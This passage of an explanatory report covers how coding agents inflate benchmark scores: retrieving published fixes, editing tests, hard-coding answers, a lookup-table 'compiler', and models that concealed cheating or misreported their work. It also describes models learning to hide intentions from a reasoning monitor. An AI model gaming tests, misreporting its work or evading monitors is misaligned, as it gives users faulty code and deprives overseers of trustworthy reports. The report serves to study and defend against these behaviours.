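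### Looking up the published fix

An agent with internet access can often look up the fix, because every SWE-bench task comes from a problem that somebody has already solved, and the solution is usually public. Some task descriptions also suggest the fix. Aleithan and colleagues objected to this in an early audit, *SWE-bench+*, and called it "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. That is a fair defense of the descriptions, but it doesn't apply to an agent that finds the finished patch.

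In 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, measured how often agents retrieve a known fix instead of working it out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read the records of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, without knowing which runs had passed. In 63% of the runs that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix. Most of these agents found it on the public web, and some found it in the project's version history, which the test environment had included by mistake. SWE-bench's developers have since removed the later history from their environments.

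Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the history hidden and the internet blocked, except for package registries:

| Model | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Agents also looked for the fix more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

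Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Claude Opus 4.8's 87 points (63%), but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. So it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without help. Even the 14-point drop may overstate its dependence on known answers, since blocking the internet also cuts off documentation that a programmer would normally read.

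Retrieval also helps explain how a score can reach 87% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. By OpenAI's more conservative count, which leaves out tasks with weak tests, about 23% of SWE-bench Pro tasks have overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 passed every other task, about ten points of its score must have come from this 23%. An agent can pass such tasks by guessing well, studying the surrounding code, or copying the human fix, which uses exactly the names the tests require.

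A copied fix is often good code, because a maintainer has already reviewed and merged it. An engineer who found an existing fix for the same bug would normally be right to use it. Retrieval may even give the person accepting the patch more reason to trust it. But it makes the benchmark score less useful for predicting how the agent will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which is what people use the score for.

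In the earlier formula, the score stands in for *s*, the share of tasks the agent solves. Suppose a company's tests pass one wrong solution in ten. If *s* is 0.87, about 1.5% of the code that passes will be wrong. If *s* is 0.73, the figure is about 3.6%, with the same agent and the same tests. The company's bugs may also be harder than the benchmark's, in which case both figures are too low.

Blocking the internet is a blunt remedy, because using it well is part of a programmer's job. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a revised version of FrontierCode instead lets agents go online but gives a run zero if the graders flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution. This requires somebody to examine what the agent did. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish such checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements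 in its tests, and a second score on tasks that have passed an audit.

Human review of the patch alone would not expose the copying. If agents had submitted copies of the original fixes, METR's maintainers would have been reading the same code as in the human patches. They would presumably have accepted about 68% of the copies, matching the human baseline, even though the agents had fixed none of the bugs themselves.

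## Agents that pass tests without doing the task

An agent that copies a published fix delivers code that works, but agents also sometimes pass tests with code that doesn't do the task. For example, an agent might make a function recognize a test's input and return the answer the test expects. This is *test gaming*, which researchers usually call reward hacking. Adding more tests has a fair chance of catching an honest mistake but helps less against gaming, because the agent fits its code to whatever tests it can see.

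### Tests that no correct program can pass

To measure gaming, somebody normally has to decide whether the agent earned each pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by altering tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, and every pass breaks them. For `page_count`, the two kinds of alteration might look like this:

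```python
# Original test
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3

# One-off: the expected answer is now wrong
assert page_count(25, 10) == 4

# Conflicting: the suite demands the right answer and a wrong one
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3
assert page_count(25, 10) == 4
```

A function can pass the one-off version by being wrong about 25 items, but no ordinary function can pass the conflicting version, because it would have to return two different results for the same input.

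Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each task exists in both versions. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers threw out any altered tests that the human fix or the unrepaired project could pass. The agents could read and edit the test files, and they had up to ten submissions, with feedback on the failures. The agents were told to leave the tests alone and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why, so the ideal score was 0%.

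| Model | One-off SWE-bench tasks passed | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% of the one-off tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. Agents gamed the contest problems much less, at least with these instructions. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of their one-off versions.

The agents passed the tests in four general ways. Some edited the tests. Others left the tests alone but changed how the program compares two values, counted calls so that the same input could produce different outputs, or wrote a special case for a test's input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got over 79% of their passes by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

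Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, object that correcting a wrong test is often what a good programmer should do. In a real project the test may be right and the written description out of date. That is a reasonable defense of an agent with no instructions about the tests, but these agents had been told to leave them alone. The experiment can't show how often agents game tests that an honest solution could pass.

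EvilGenie comes closer to answering that. Its 154 problems also come from LiveCodeBench, and the agent can read and edit the tests, but the tests for 145 of the problems are sound. On those, Codex running GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of its solutions, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI in none. The other nine problems have faulty tests, most of which accept only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these problems, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large, and the audits of SWE-bench suggest that faulty tests are common.

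These rates affect the earlier calculation, in which an agent solves 600 of 1,000 tasks and the tests pass one in ten honest wrong solutions. If the agent never games the tests, 94% of the passing code is correct. If it games them on 2% of the 400 tasks it can't solve, 93% is correct. If it games them on 20% of those tasks, 80 gamed solutions and 32 honest mistakes pass, and 84% is correct.

### Models released in 2026

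Newer models still game tests, and rates differ widely even within one company. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Anthropic's 5.5 models on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks in November. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. Every pass came from a special case or a bent rule in the solution itself. The prompts and tools differ from those behind GPT-5's 2.9%, so the results aren't directly comparable.

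Anthropic has also tested models on its own impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives gaming rates of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction against gaming lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, then tried to conceal what it had done. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure based on how long its tasks would take a person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6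 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR's conclusion that none of the numbers is "a robust measurement".

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models game tests more, so a team choosing an agent can't infer its honesty from its benchmark scores. In ImpossibleBench, the more capable models generally gamed more, although newer Claude models gamed less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *CheatBench* (2026) planted clues to the answers in tasks such as protein design and creative writing. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and used more of those they found. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests and attributed the differences largely to how developers train each model. Ghosh's results fit that view, since the mid-sized model was by far the worst of the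 three.

### Instructions, locked files and a way to stop

The wording of the instructions can strongly affect how often agents game the tests. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt but 1% with the strictest of the four prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared, and o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Both models stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the loosest prompt's instruction to pass all the tests, so that instruction does not seem to explain the gaming. None of the prompts made a significant difference to scores on the original problems.

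Prompt wording had less effect in the larger SWE-bench projects. GPT-5 passed 66% of the conflicting tasks with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 55% and 50%.

Ghosh tried adding a single sentence to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same 60 one-off tasks each time:

| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to look for cheating | 8 |
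| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

With these sentences added, the model solved as many of the unaltered tasks as before, so there is little reason to leave them out. But they were tested on short contest problems, where ImpossibleBench also found instructions most effective. A company with a large codebase may not see the same reduction.

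Another remedy is to make the test files read-only. When Zhong and colleagues did this, agents could no longer pass by editing the tests, and they still did well on the original tasks. The change helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It would not have prevented any of the 55 gamed passes that Ghosh collected, because none of them involved an edited test. Locking the files is still worthwhile, since it removes one way to cheat and has almost no downside.

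Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks because agents could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Across all the models, allowing multiple submissions with feedback raised the share of original SWE-bench tasks solved from 80% to 83% and the share of conflicting tasks passed from 33% to 38%. If many of the tests are faulty, more of the extra passes may therefore be bad.

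Agents also need a way to give up. ImpossibleBench's strict prompt told them to stop when a test was wrong, but the program running them kept returning the failures and prompting them to try again. Zhong and colleagues then added a phrase that an agent could submit to end the run and call for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Matter's experiment with missing packages, in which some agents could report the problem, had a similar result.

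### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

Most real tests match their specification, but an agent can still pass them without building what the user asked for. SpecBench, the benchmark that showed that Claude's C Compiler accepts invalid programs, measures this on ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues wrote its 30 tasks, which range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

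The agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. An average of 93 held-out tests then check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test checks all three in one query. According to the specification, users will combine features, and a reference program passes every test, so the held-out tests require nothing new or impossible. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and held-out pass rates the reward hacking gap.

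One study ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode inside outer programs that repeatedly asked for improvements and chose which version to develop further. Nearly every combination of agent and outer program ended with a close to perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied a lot. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, whichever outer program ran it.

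Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. On that line, doubling the code size adds about eight points, and going from the smallest task to the largest adds about 50. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

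Size explains only 21% of the variation (R² = 0.21). It is also correlated with programming language. Most of the tasks under 10,000 lines are in Python, and all of those with 25,000 lines or more are in C or Go. C is harder to get right, so some of the 27 points may be due to language.

The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out tests, whose programs weren't in the table.

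Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. It was a much better product than the shortcut, but the outer program ranked versions by visible score and discarded it. The agent came up with the shortcut, but an automatic rule selected it, so the selection involved no dishonest intent. A team that generates ten solutions and keeps the one that passes the most tests runs the same risk.

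### Gaming or lack of skill

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. When Zhao and colleagues read the generated programs, they far more often found edge cases that the agent had missed, or features that failed when combined, though each worked alone. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had separate code for joining, grouping and filtering that shared no record of which columns existed, so grouping by a column from a joined table failed. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate, but they still count the 65-point difference between its two pass rates toward the "reward hacking gap".

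A gap between an agent's scores on the visible tests and on a harder suite doesn't prove that the agent gamed the visible tests, so a name for the gap that implies gaming is hard to defend. The argument for such a name is that a correct program would pass both suites. But a half-correct program written in good faith would also do worse on the harder one. Suppose an agent handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It would pass 95% of the tests that use one feature and about 86% of those that use three (0.95³), a gap of about nine points without any gaming.

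Several of the study's own results point to skill as an explanation for the gaps. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, even though nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests, so a large gap isn't always a sign of cheating. A small gap doesn't always mean the code is good either. On the compiler task, the tree-search runs had a median gap of 55 points, and the runs with no gap produced compilers that didn't work.

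Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation either. If the failures were independent slips, the agent would have to get each feature wrong about 30% of the time to bring the held-out score down to 35% (assuming each test uses three features), and then the visible score couldn't be 100%. The agent must have fitted its code to the cases it could see. Showing it tests that combine features can reveal whether it could have done better. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agents had been able to do most of the missing work, but the original visible tests didn't check for it. On several other tasks the extra tests changed almost nothing, which suggests that the combinations were too hard for the agents.

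SpecBench is therefore good evidence of how far a visible score can overstate a program's quality, but it says little about how often agents cheat. ImpossibleBench is better evidence of cheating, because even a skilled agent can't pass its tests honestly. Somebody deciding whether to accept a database may not care whether the agent cheated or lacked skill, since the queries fail either way. The cause does matter for fixing the problem, because telling an agent not to cheat won't teach it to design a database.

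### How training can teach gaming

Developers train coding models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, and software scores each attempt, often by running tests. Training then makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in late 2025 that developers have to design these tasks carefully, or the model may learn unintended solutions that also score well.

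Training is most likely to teach a model to game tests when the task is too hard for it to solve honestly. In a simplified version of a common method, the training program subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each attempt's score, then reinforces each attempt in proportion to the difference. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at such a task, of which 15 fail honestly and score 0, and one games the tests and scores 1. The average is 1/16, so the gamed attempt gets about +0.94 and each honest one gets about −0.06. Training then makes the model more likely to game the tests and slightly less likely to repeat its honest attempts.

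If eight of the 16 attempts had solved the task properly, the gamed one would get only +0.44, the same as each of the eight honest solutions. Training therefore reinforces gaming most strongly when no honest attempt passes, either because the model lacks the skill or because the test is wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a real case, though it involved passwords instead of tests. Some training tasks opened at a login screen without supplying a password, and attempts that guessed one scored better. When Anthropic then tried its models on other login screens, every production model guessed in every run. A wider audit found that about half of the environments for training computer use rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had checked environments before using them, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough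 to find the openings. It removed the affected environments from later training runs.

Anthropic counted how often models training on coding tasks earned a reward by getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task. Mythos 5.1 did this in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, at 20% to 28% of episodes on a set of environments that several models shared. Even at a rate of 0.06%, training would reward cheating 600 times in a million episodes.

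Zhao and colleagues cite two experiments suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more likely to cheat. Thaman (2026) found that it raised the rate at which models exploited loopholes from 0.6% to 13.9%. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that when 1% of the examples in an earlier training stage involved cheating, severe gaming followed once reinforcement learning began.

It is less clear what the model has learned. Ghosh's records suggest that the Claude 5.5 models do not always wait for honest attempts to fail before gaming the tests. In 16 of the 55 gamed runs, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of consecutive failures also predicted which runs would end in gaming no better than chance. The agents seem to have read the tests, noticed the odd one and fitted the code to it.

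The agents may take the tests to be the real requirement, but that would explain only some of their behavior. It would explain why an explicit rule against special cases almost stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5 from writing them. The agents also named the special case in all 55 runs when asked for a final report, which is not what one would expect if they were trying to deceive. But a misunderstanding doesn't explain why "This session is recorded." had nearly as large an effect, since that sentence gives no information about what the user wants. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5 gamed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks after explicit instructions to stop. Different models may do it for different reasons.

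Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned special cases only when Ghosh asked for a report, so a team should ask every agent what it changed and what the user ought to know. But the team can't rely on the answer alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating, and Anthropic found that in 0.18% of training episodes on the shared environments, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done.

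### Model judges and held-out tests

Another language model can read the finished work and decide whether the agent gamed the tests. This worked very well in EvilGenie, where Gabor and colleagues gave each judge the problem and the submitted code, then compared its verdicts with their own review. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes and GPT-5's only mistake was one false alarm. However, the 308 submissions, including those for the faulty problems, contained only 12 cases of gaming, and people reviewed only the submissions that some automatic method had flagged, plus a sample of the rest.

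Model judges catch less test gaming on larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 57% to 65%. One missed run involved a task to make Django use two new option names in place of outdated ones. Because a test required the outdated name, the agent kept preferring it, and the judge accepted the agent's excuse that this was for "backward compatibility".

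Ghosh's later judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did better. It caught all 55 gamed runs, even when it saw only the agents' final reports, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. But these were again short contest problems, and the agents had admitted the gaming in their reports. Nobody has shown that a current judge does as well on a large codebase when the agent makes excuses for gaming the tests.

A good judge can still produce mostly false alarms if gaming is rare. Ghosh's judge flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, or 2.5%. Suppose it is run on 1,000 passing solutions, seven of them gamed, which is close to Codex's rate in EvilGenie. If it flags all seven and about 25 honest ones, only about one flag in five is correct. If 430 were gamed and it flagged them all, 97% of its flags would be correct. One in five may be too low, because the honest runs that Ghosh's judge flagged did contain something odd,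 such as code adapted to fit a faulty control test. Even at that rate, checking the 32 flagged solutions is much less work than checking all 1,000.

Training the agent until the judge stops flagging its work raises the old problem of using one check both to guide the work and to judge it. Ghosh cites a warning from Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). A monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of gaming, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. But with too much training against the monitor, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept gaming the task.

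Held-out tests helped Gabor and colleagues much less. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were gamed, and three were *heuristics*, partial solutions such as one that works for small inputs and guesses for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, visible and held-out. The held-out tests therefore flagged some honest attempts and missed some solutions that the judge caught.

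Those four honest failures are false alarms only if the aim is to catch cheating. Someone who wants working code would be glad to know about them. On the sound problems, the only gamed submission that passed the held-out tests came from an agent that had tampered with the test script but still solved the problem correctly. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter to reduce calls to the judge.

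Held-out tests appear far more valuable in SpecBench than in EvilGenie, probably because the two groups chose them differently. EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones, so code that handles one set will usually handle the other. SpecBench's held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check separately. As with Regehr's two compiler fuzzers, a different kind of test can reveal more than further tests of the same kind.

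### Showing the agent more tests

If agents neglect what the visible tests leave out, the obvious remedy is to make those tests cover more. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two steps, first adding visible tests that combine features, then adding combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. They kept the held-out suite unchanged.

The best result was on the SQL database, where the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth nine points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests that required conflicting changes to closely connected code. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern. Longer searches didn't reliably help either. The gap never disappeared as the agents kept revising, and the worst cases often got worse, much as the retry formula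 suggests.

So more thorough visible tests are worth trying when the agent can do the work but hasn't been asked to. If it can't do the work, the extra checks give it more to fit its code to. The only way to tell which is the case is to hold some tests back and check whether the score on those rises too. A team that moves its best held-out tests into the visible suite has to write new ones, or it can no longer measure the gap between visible and held-out scores.

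## Tests written by the agent itself

Agents often write the tests as well as the code, especially when a project has no tests for the part they are changing. Passing these tests is weaker evidence that the code is correct than passing tests written by somebody else, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

### One mistake in two places

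Suppose the agent writes `page_count` and then a test for it:

```python
def page_count(items: int, per_page: int) -> int:
    return items // per_page + 1

def test_page_count():
    assert page_count(20, 10) == 3
```

The right answer is 2. The tests with 7 and 25 items missed this mistake because those inputs don't trigger it, but this test uses one that does and still passes because it expects 3. The agent may have misread the requirement, perhaps by assuming that the shop wants a spare page at the end, and based both the code and the expected answer on that. Or it may have run the function, seen a 3 and copied it into the test. Either way, *b* for this mistake is 1, and more tests written in the same way wouldn't lower it. An agent that later corrects the function will also see the test fail and may put the extra page back.

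*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's code and tests missed the same situation. In the benchmark's full task, an agent sets up a project, fixes an issue and writes tests for the fix. For one issue, the agent had to make NodeBB, a forum program, delete profile pictures from the disk once users had removed them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code left pictures behind when a user's account was deleted. Its tests covered three of the four main situations, but not account deletion. The benchmark's judge, also an AI agent, found the fault by writing the missing test.

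### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Shared errors are a problem for human authors too. Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having several people write the same program and using the answer most versions gave. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile.

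Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

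A second author is still worth having. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input, so most were right on any given input. But the experiment is evidence against multiplying two authors' miss rates together as though their mistakes were unrelated. An agent testing its own code is in a worse position than those students, who had not seen each other's programs.

### Tests from a fresh session

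Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code affects a model's ability to write tests that detect the fault. They used five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three collections of short Python tasks. They collected faulty functions written by models, excluding those that failed more than half of the reference tests. They then asked for tests either in the same conversation as the faulty function, which was presented as the model's own work, or in a new session containing only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty function and passed on a correct one.

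Tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from a fresh session detected about 25%. All five models did better in the fresh session. In a separate comparison, giving a model the task description along with the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone, so models that can see the code seem to rely mainly on it. Asking them to reason step by step first, or to check their tests afterwards, didn't close the gap.

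The difference probably comes from the answers the tests expect. Tests written from the description alone detected more faults, even though they often tried fewer inputs on which the faulty function went wrong. Many of the other tests must therefore have reached the fault and then expected the wrong result, as the five-line example does. The size of the test suites doesn't explain the difference, and neither does coverage, since both kinds of suite ran at least 95% of the code's lines on average.

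For an agent that solves 60% of its tasks, passing tests that miss 86% of faults would raise confidence in its code to only 64%. Passing tests written in a fresh session, which miss 75%, would raise it to 67%. Both confidence figures are probably too low for current agents on ordinary mistakes, because the models were mostly small and Konstantinou and colleagues chose the faults that were hardest to expose. The advantage of a fresh session is the more useful result, and using one takes almost no extra effort.

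The experiment didn't compare a fresh session of the same model with a session of a different one. A different model should miss somewhat different errors, so using one may well help. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as they did with the invented package names.

### Failing before the fix and passing after it

When a correct fix is available, a test written for a bug can be checked by running it on both versions of the code. It should fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. SWE-bench chose its own tests by this rule. The rule is a sensible minimum, but a poor test can meet it.

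One reason is that a test can fail on the old code without checking for the bug. In a SWE-Cycle task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, an agent's tests began by importing a function that existed only after the fix. The import failed on the old code before any test ran, but it worked on the fixed code and the tests passed. The results would have been the same if the tests had checked only that 1 equals 1, yet a conventional scoring script gave them full marks.

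Any test of a new function fails until the function exists, so such a failure doesn't prove that the test is bad, but it isn't evidence that the test is good either. Guan and colleagues have their judge check why the test failed and give only half the marks for that part if the cause was a missing import. A team can apply a similar check by accepting a failure only if the program ran and gave a wrong answer.

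The rule also checks tests against only one correct fix, although most bugs can be fixed in several ways, and against no incorrect fixes. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes multiple correct and incorrect fixes. It has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches by coding agents, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. An agent writes tests for an issue, and the benchmark runs them on the old code, the reference fix and every patch for that issue.

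| Model | Tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 89% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 84% | 62% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 86% | 67% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 6.0% |

The last column is a harsh measure because one wrong verdict among some 130 patches is enough to fail a task. The differences between the top three models in that column aren't statistically significant. The tasks are also harder than average because Lu, Wang and colleagues removed those on which a panel of agents consistently met the before-and-after rule.

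The two middle columns are more informative, but only when read together, because a suite that rejects everything would reject 100% of incorrect patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests pass about 11% of the incorrect patches and 50% of the correct ones, so a correct patch is 4.4 times as likely to pass. For Claude Opus 5 the ratio is 4.7, although its tests reject fewer incorrect patches. If 60% of an agent's patches were correct, 87% of those that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct, as would 88% of those that passed Claude Opus 5's. But GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would also reject half of the correct patches, and Claude Opus 5's would reject a third.

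One task shows that a test can be too lenient in one respect and too strict in another. Caddy, a web server, failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix. However, the official tests check the order of the addresses and Sol's test did not, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

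The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so it's debatable whether the first of these was a mistake. The benchmark treats the official tests' results as correct. Lu, Wang and colleagues used a language model to audit those tests, reviewed the results by hand and dropped many tasks as a result, but they kept the Caddy task. Some of the errors in the table may therefore be faults in the official tests.

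### Planting faults on purpose

*Mutation testing* needs no collection of patches. It makes small faults in working code and checks whether the tests notice:

1. Run the tests on the unchanged code. They must all pass.
2. Make a copy with one small change, called a *mutant*. A tool might turn a plus into a minus or alter a number.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" it. If all pass, it has survived.
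4. Repeat with many other changes. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score.
5. Look at each survivor. Either the tests have a gap, or the change makes no difference to what the program does.

A correct `page_count` could return `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`. Here are four mutants of it, tried on tests that all use ten items per page:

| Change | Tests with 7 and 25 items | The same plus 20 items | The same plus 21 items |
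|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole body with `return 0` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Change `+` to `-` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Delete `- 1` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Change `- 1` to `- 2` | Survives | Survives | Killed |

The original two tests still pass when `- 1` is deleted, so they can't detect the empty third page that the deletion brings back. The last mutant is one page short for 21 items, which suggests a test that few people would think of. All the suites run every line of the function, so a coverage report would show no difference between them.

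In 90 of its tasks, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) grades agents using the crudest kind of mutant. An agent writes tests for code that already works. The benchmark then replaces the body of the relevant function with a stub that does nothing useful, and the tests should fail.

In one task, the function was `handle_mail_rule`, from the document manager paperless-ngx. The function goes through a mailbox and can, for example, mark messages as read, move them or delete them. The stub was `return 0`. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with a mailbox of messages that the program had already seen, so there was nothing to do. The test expected a result of 0, no recorded calls and two messages still in the mailbox. The stub passed because a function that does nothing meets all three conditions. The reference tests use mailboxes where there is work to do. The stub fails one in which deleting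 messages should shrink the mailbox from three messages to one.

An agent passed a task only if its tests failed on the stub and covered the cases experienced engineers had listed, and if it described those tests accurately. GPT-5.4 in Codex did best, passing 44% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39% in Claude Code and 43% in a simpler agent program, and the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, passed 19%. Models met the stub requirement roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they covered the listed cases.

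Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents mainly test the "happy path", where everything goes normally. They rarely check what a function must *not* do or what it should leave unchanged. The mailbox test doesn't fit this description well, because it covered an unusual case. It was weak because a working function and a broken one give the same result in that case. The table suggests that the stub is also the easiest mutant to kill, so tests that pass on it are very weak. Tests that fail on it might still miss a change as small as a deleted `- 1`.

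A more basic limit of mutation testing is that it takes the present code as correct and measures whether tests react to changes in it. The wrong test in the five-line example scores well because it fails whenever the `+ 1` is deleted, changed to `+ 2` or replaced with `return 0`. A high mutation score therefore can't rule out expected answers that the agent copied from a faulty program. Property-based tests are less prone to this problem, since a rule such as "the last page must not be empty" contains no answer to copy.

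### Where agent-written tests help

Much of the code agents put in test files prints values rather than checking them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Claude Opus 4.5's test files contained about four statements that print a value for every one that checks something. The agent was mostly using the files to see what the program did, as a programmer does when debugging.

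Writing more test files didn't clearly improve the agents' fixes. GPT-5.2 normally wrote new test files for 2% of issues and solved 359 of 500. When Chen and colleagues told it to write them, it did so for nearly all the issues and again solved 359, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. Kimi K2 Thinking, told not to write any, read 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and solved 13 fewer issues. The drop in solved issues isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to six percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the result may not carry over to a new project without any.

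Two other papers are more favorable. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that generates tests from an issue and uses them to guide the repair. On average, only 23% to 46% of its tests were correct, compared with 13% when a model wrote tests without extra guidance, yet the paper reports that the imperfect tests improved the results substantially. Guan and colleagues found that removing the test-writing step from the full task lowered the scores of agents' code.

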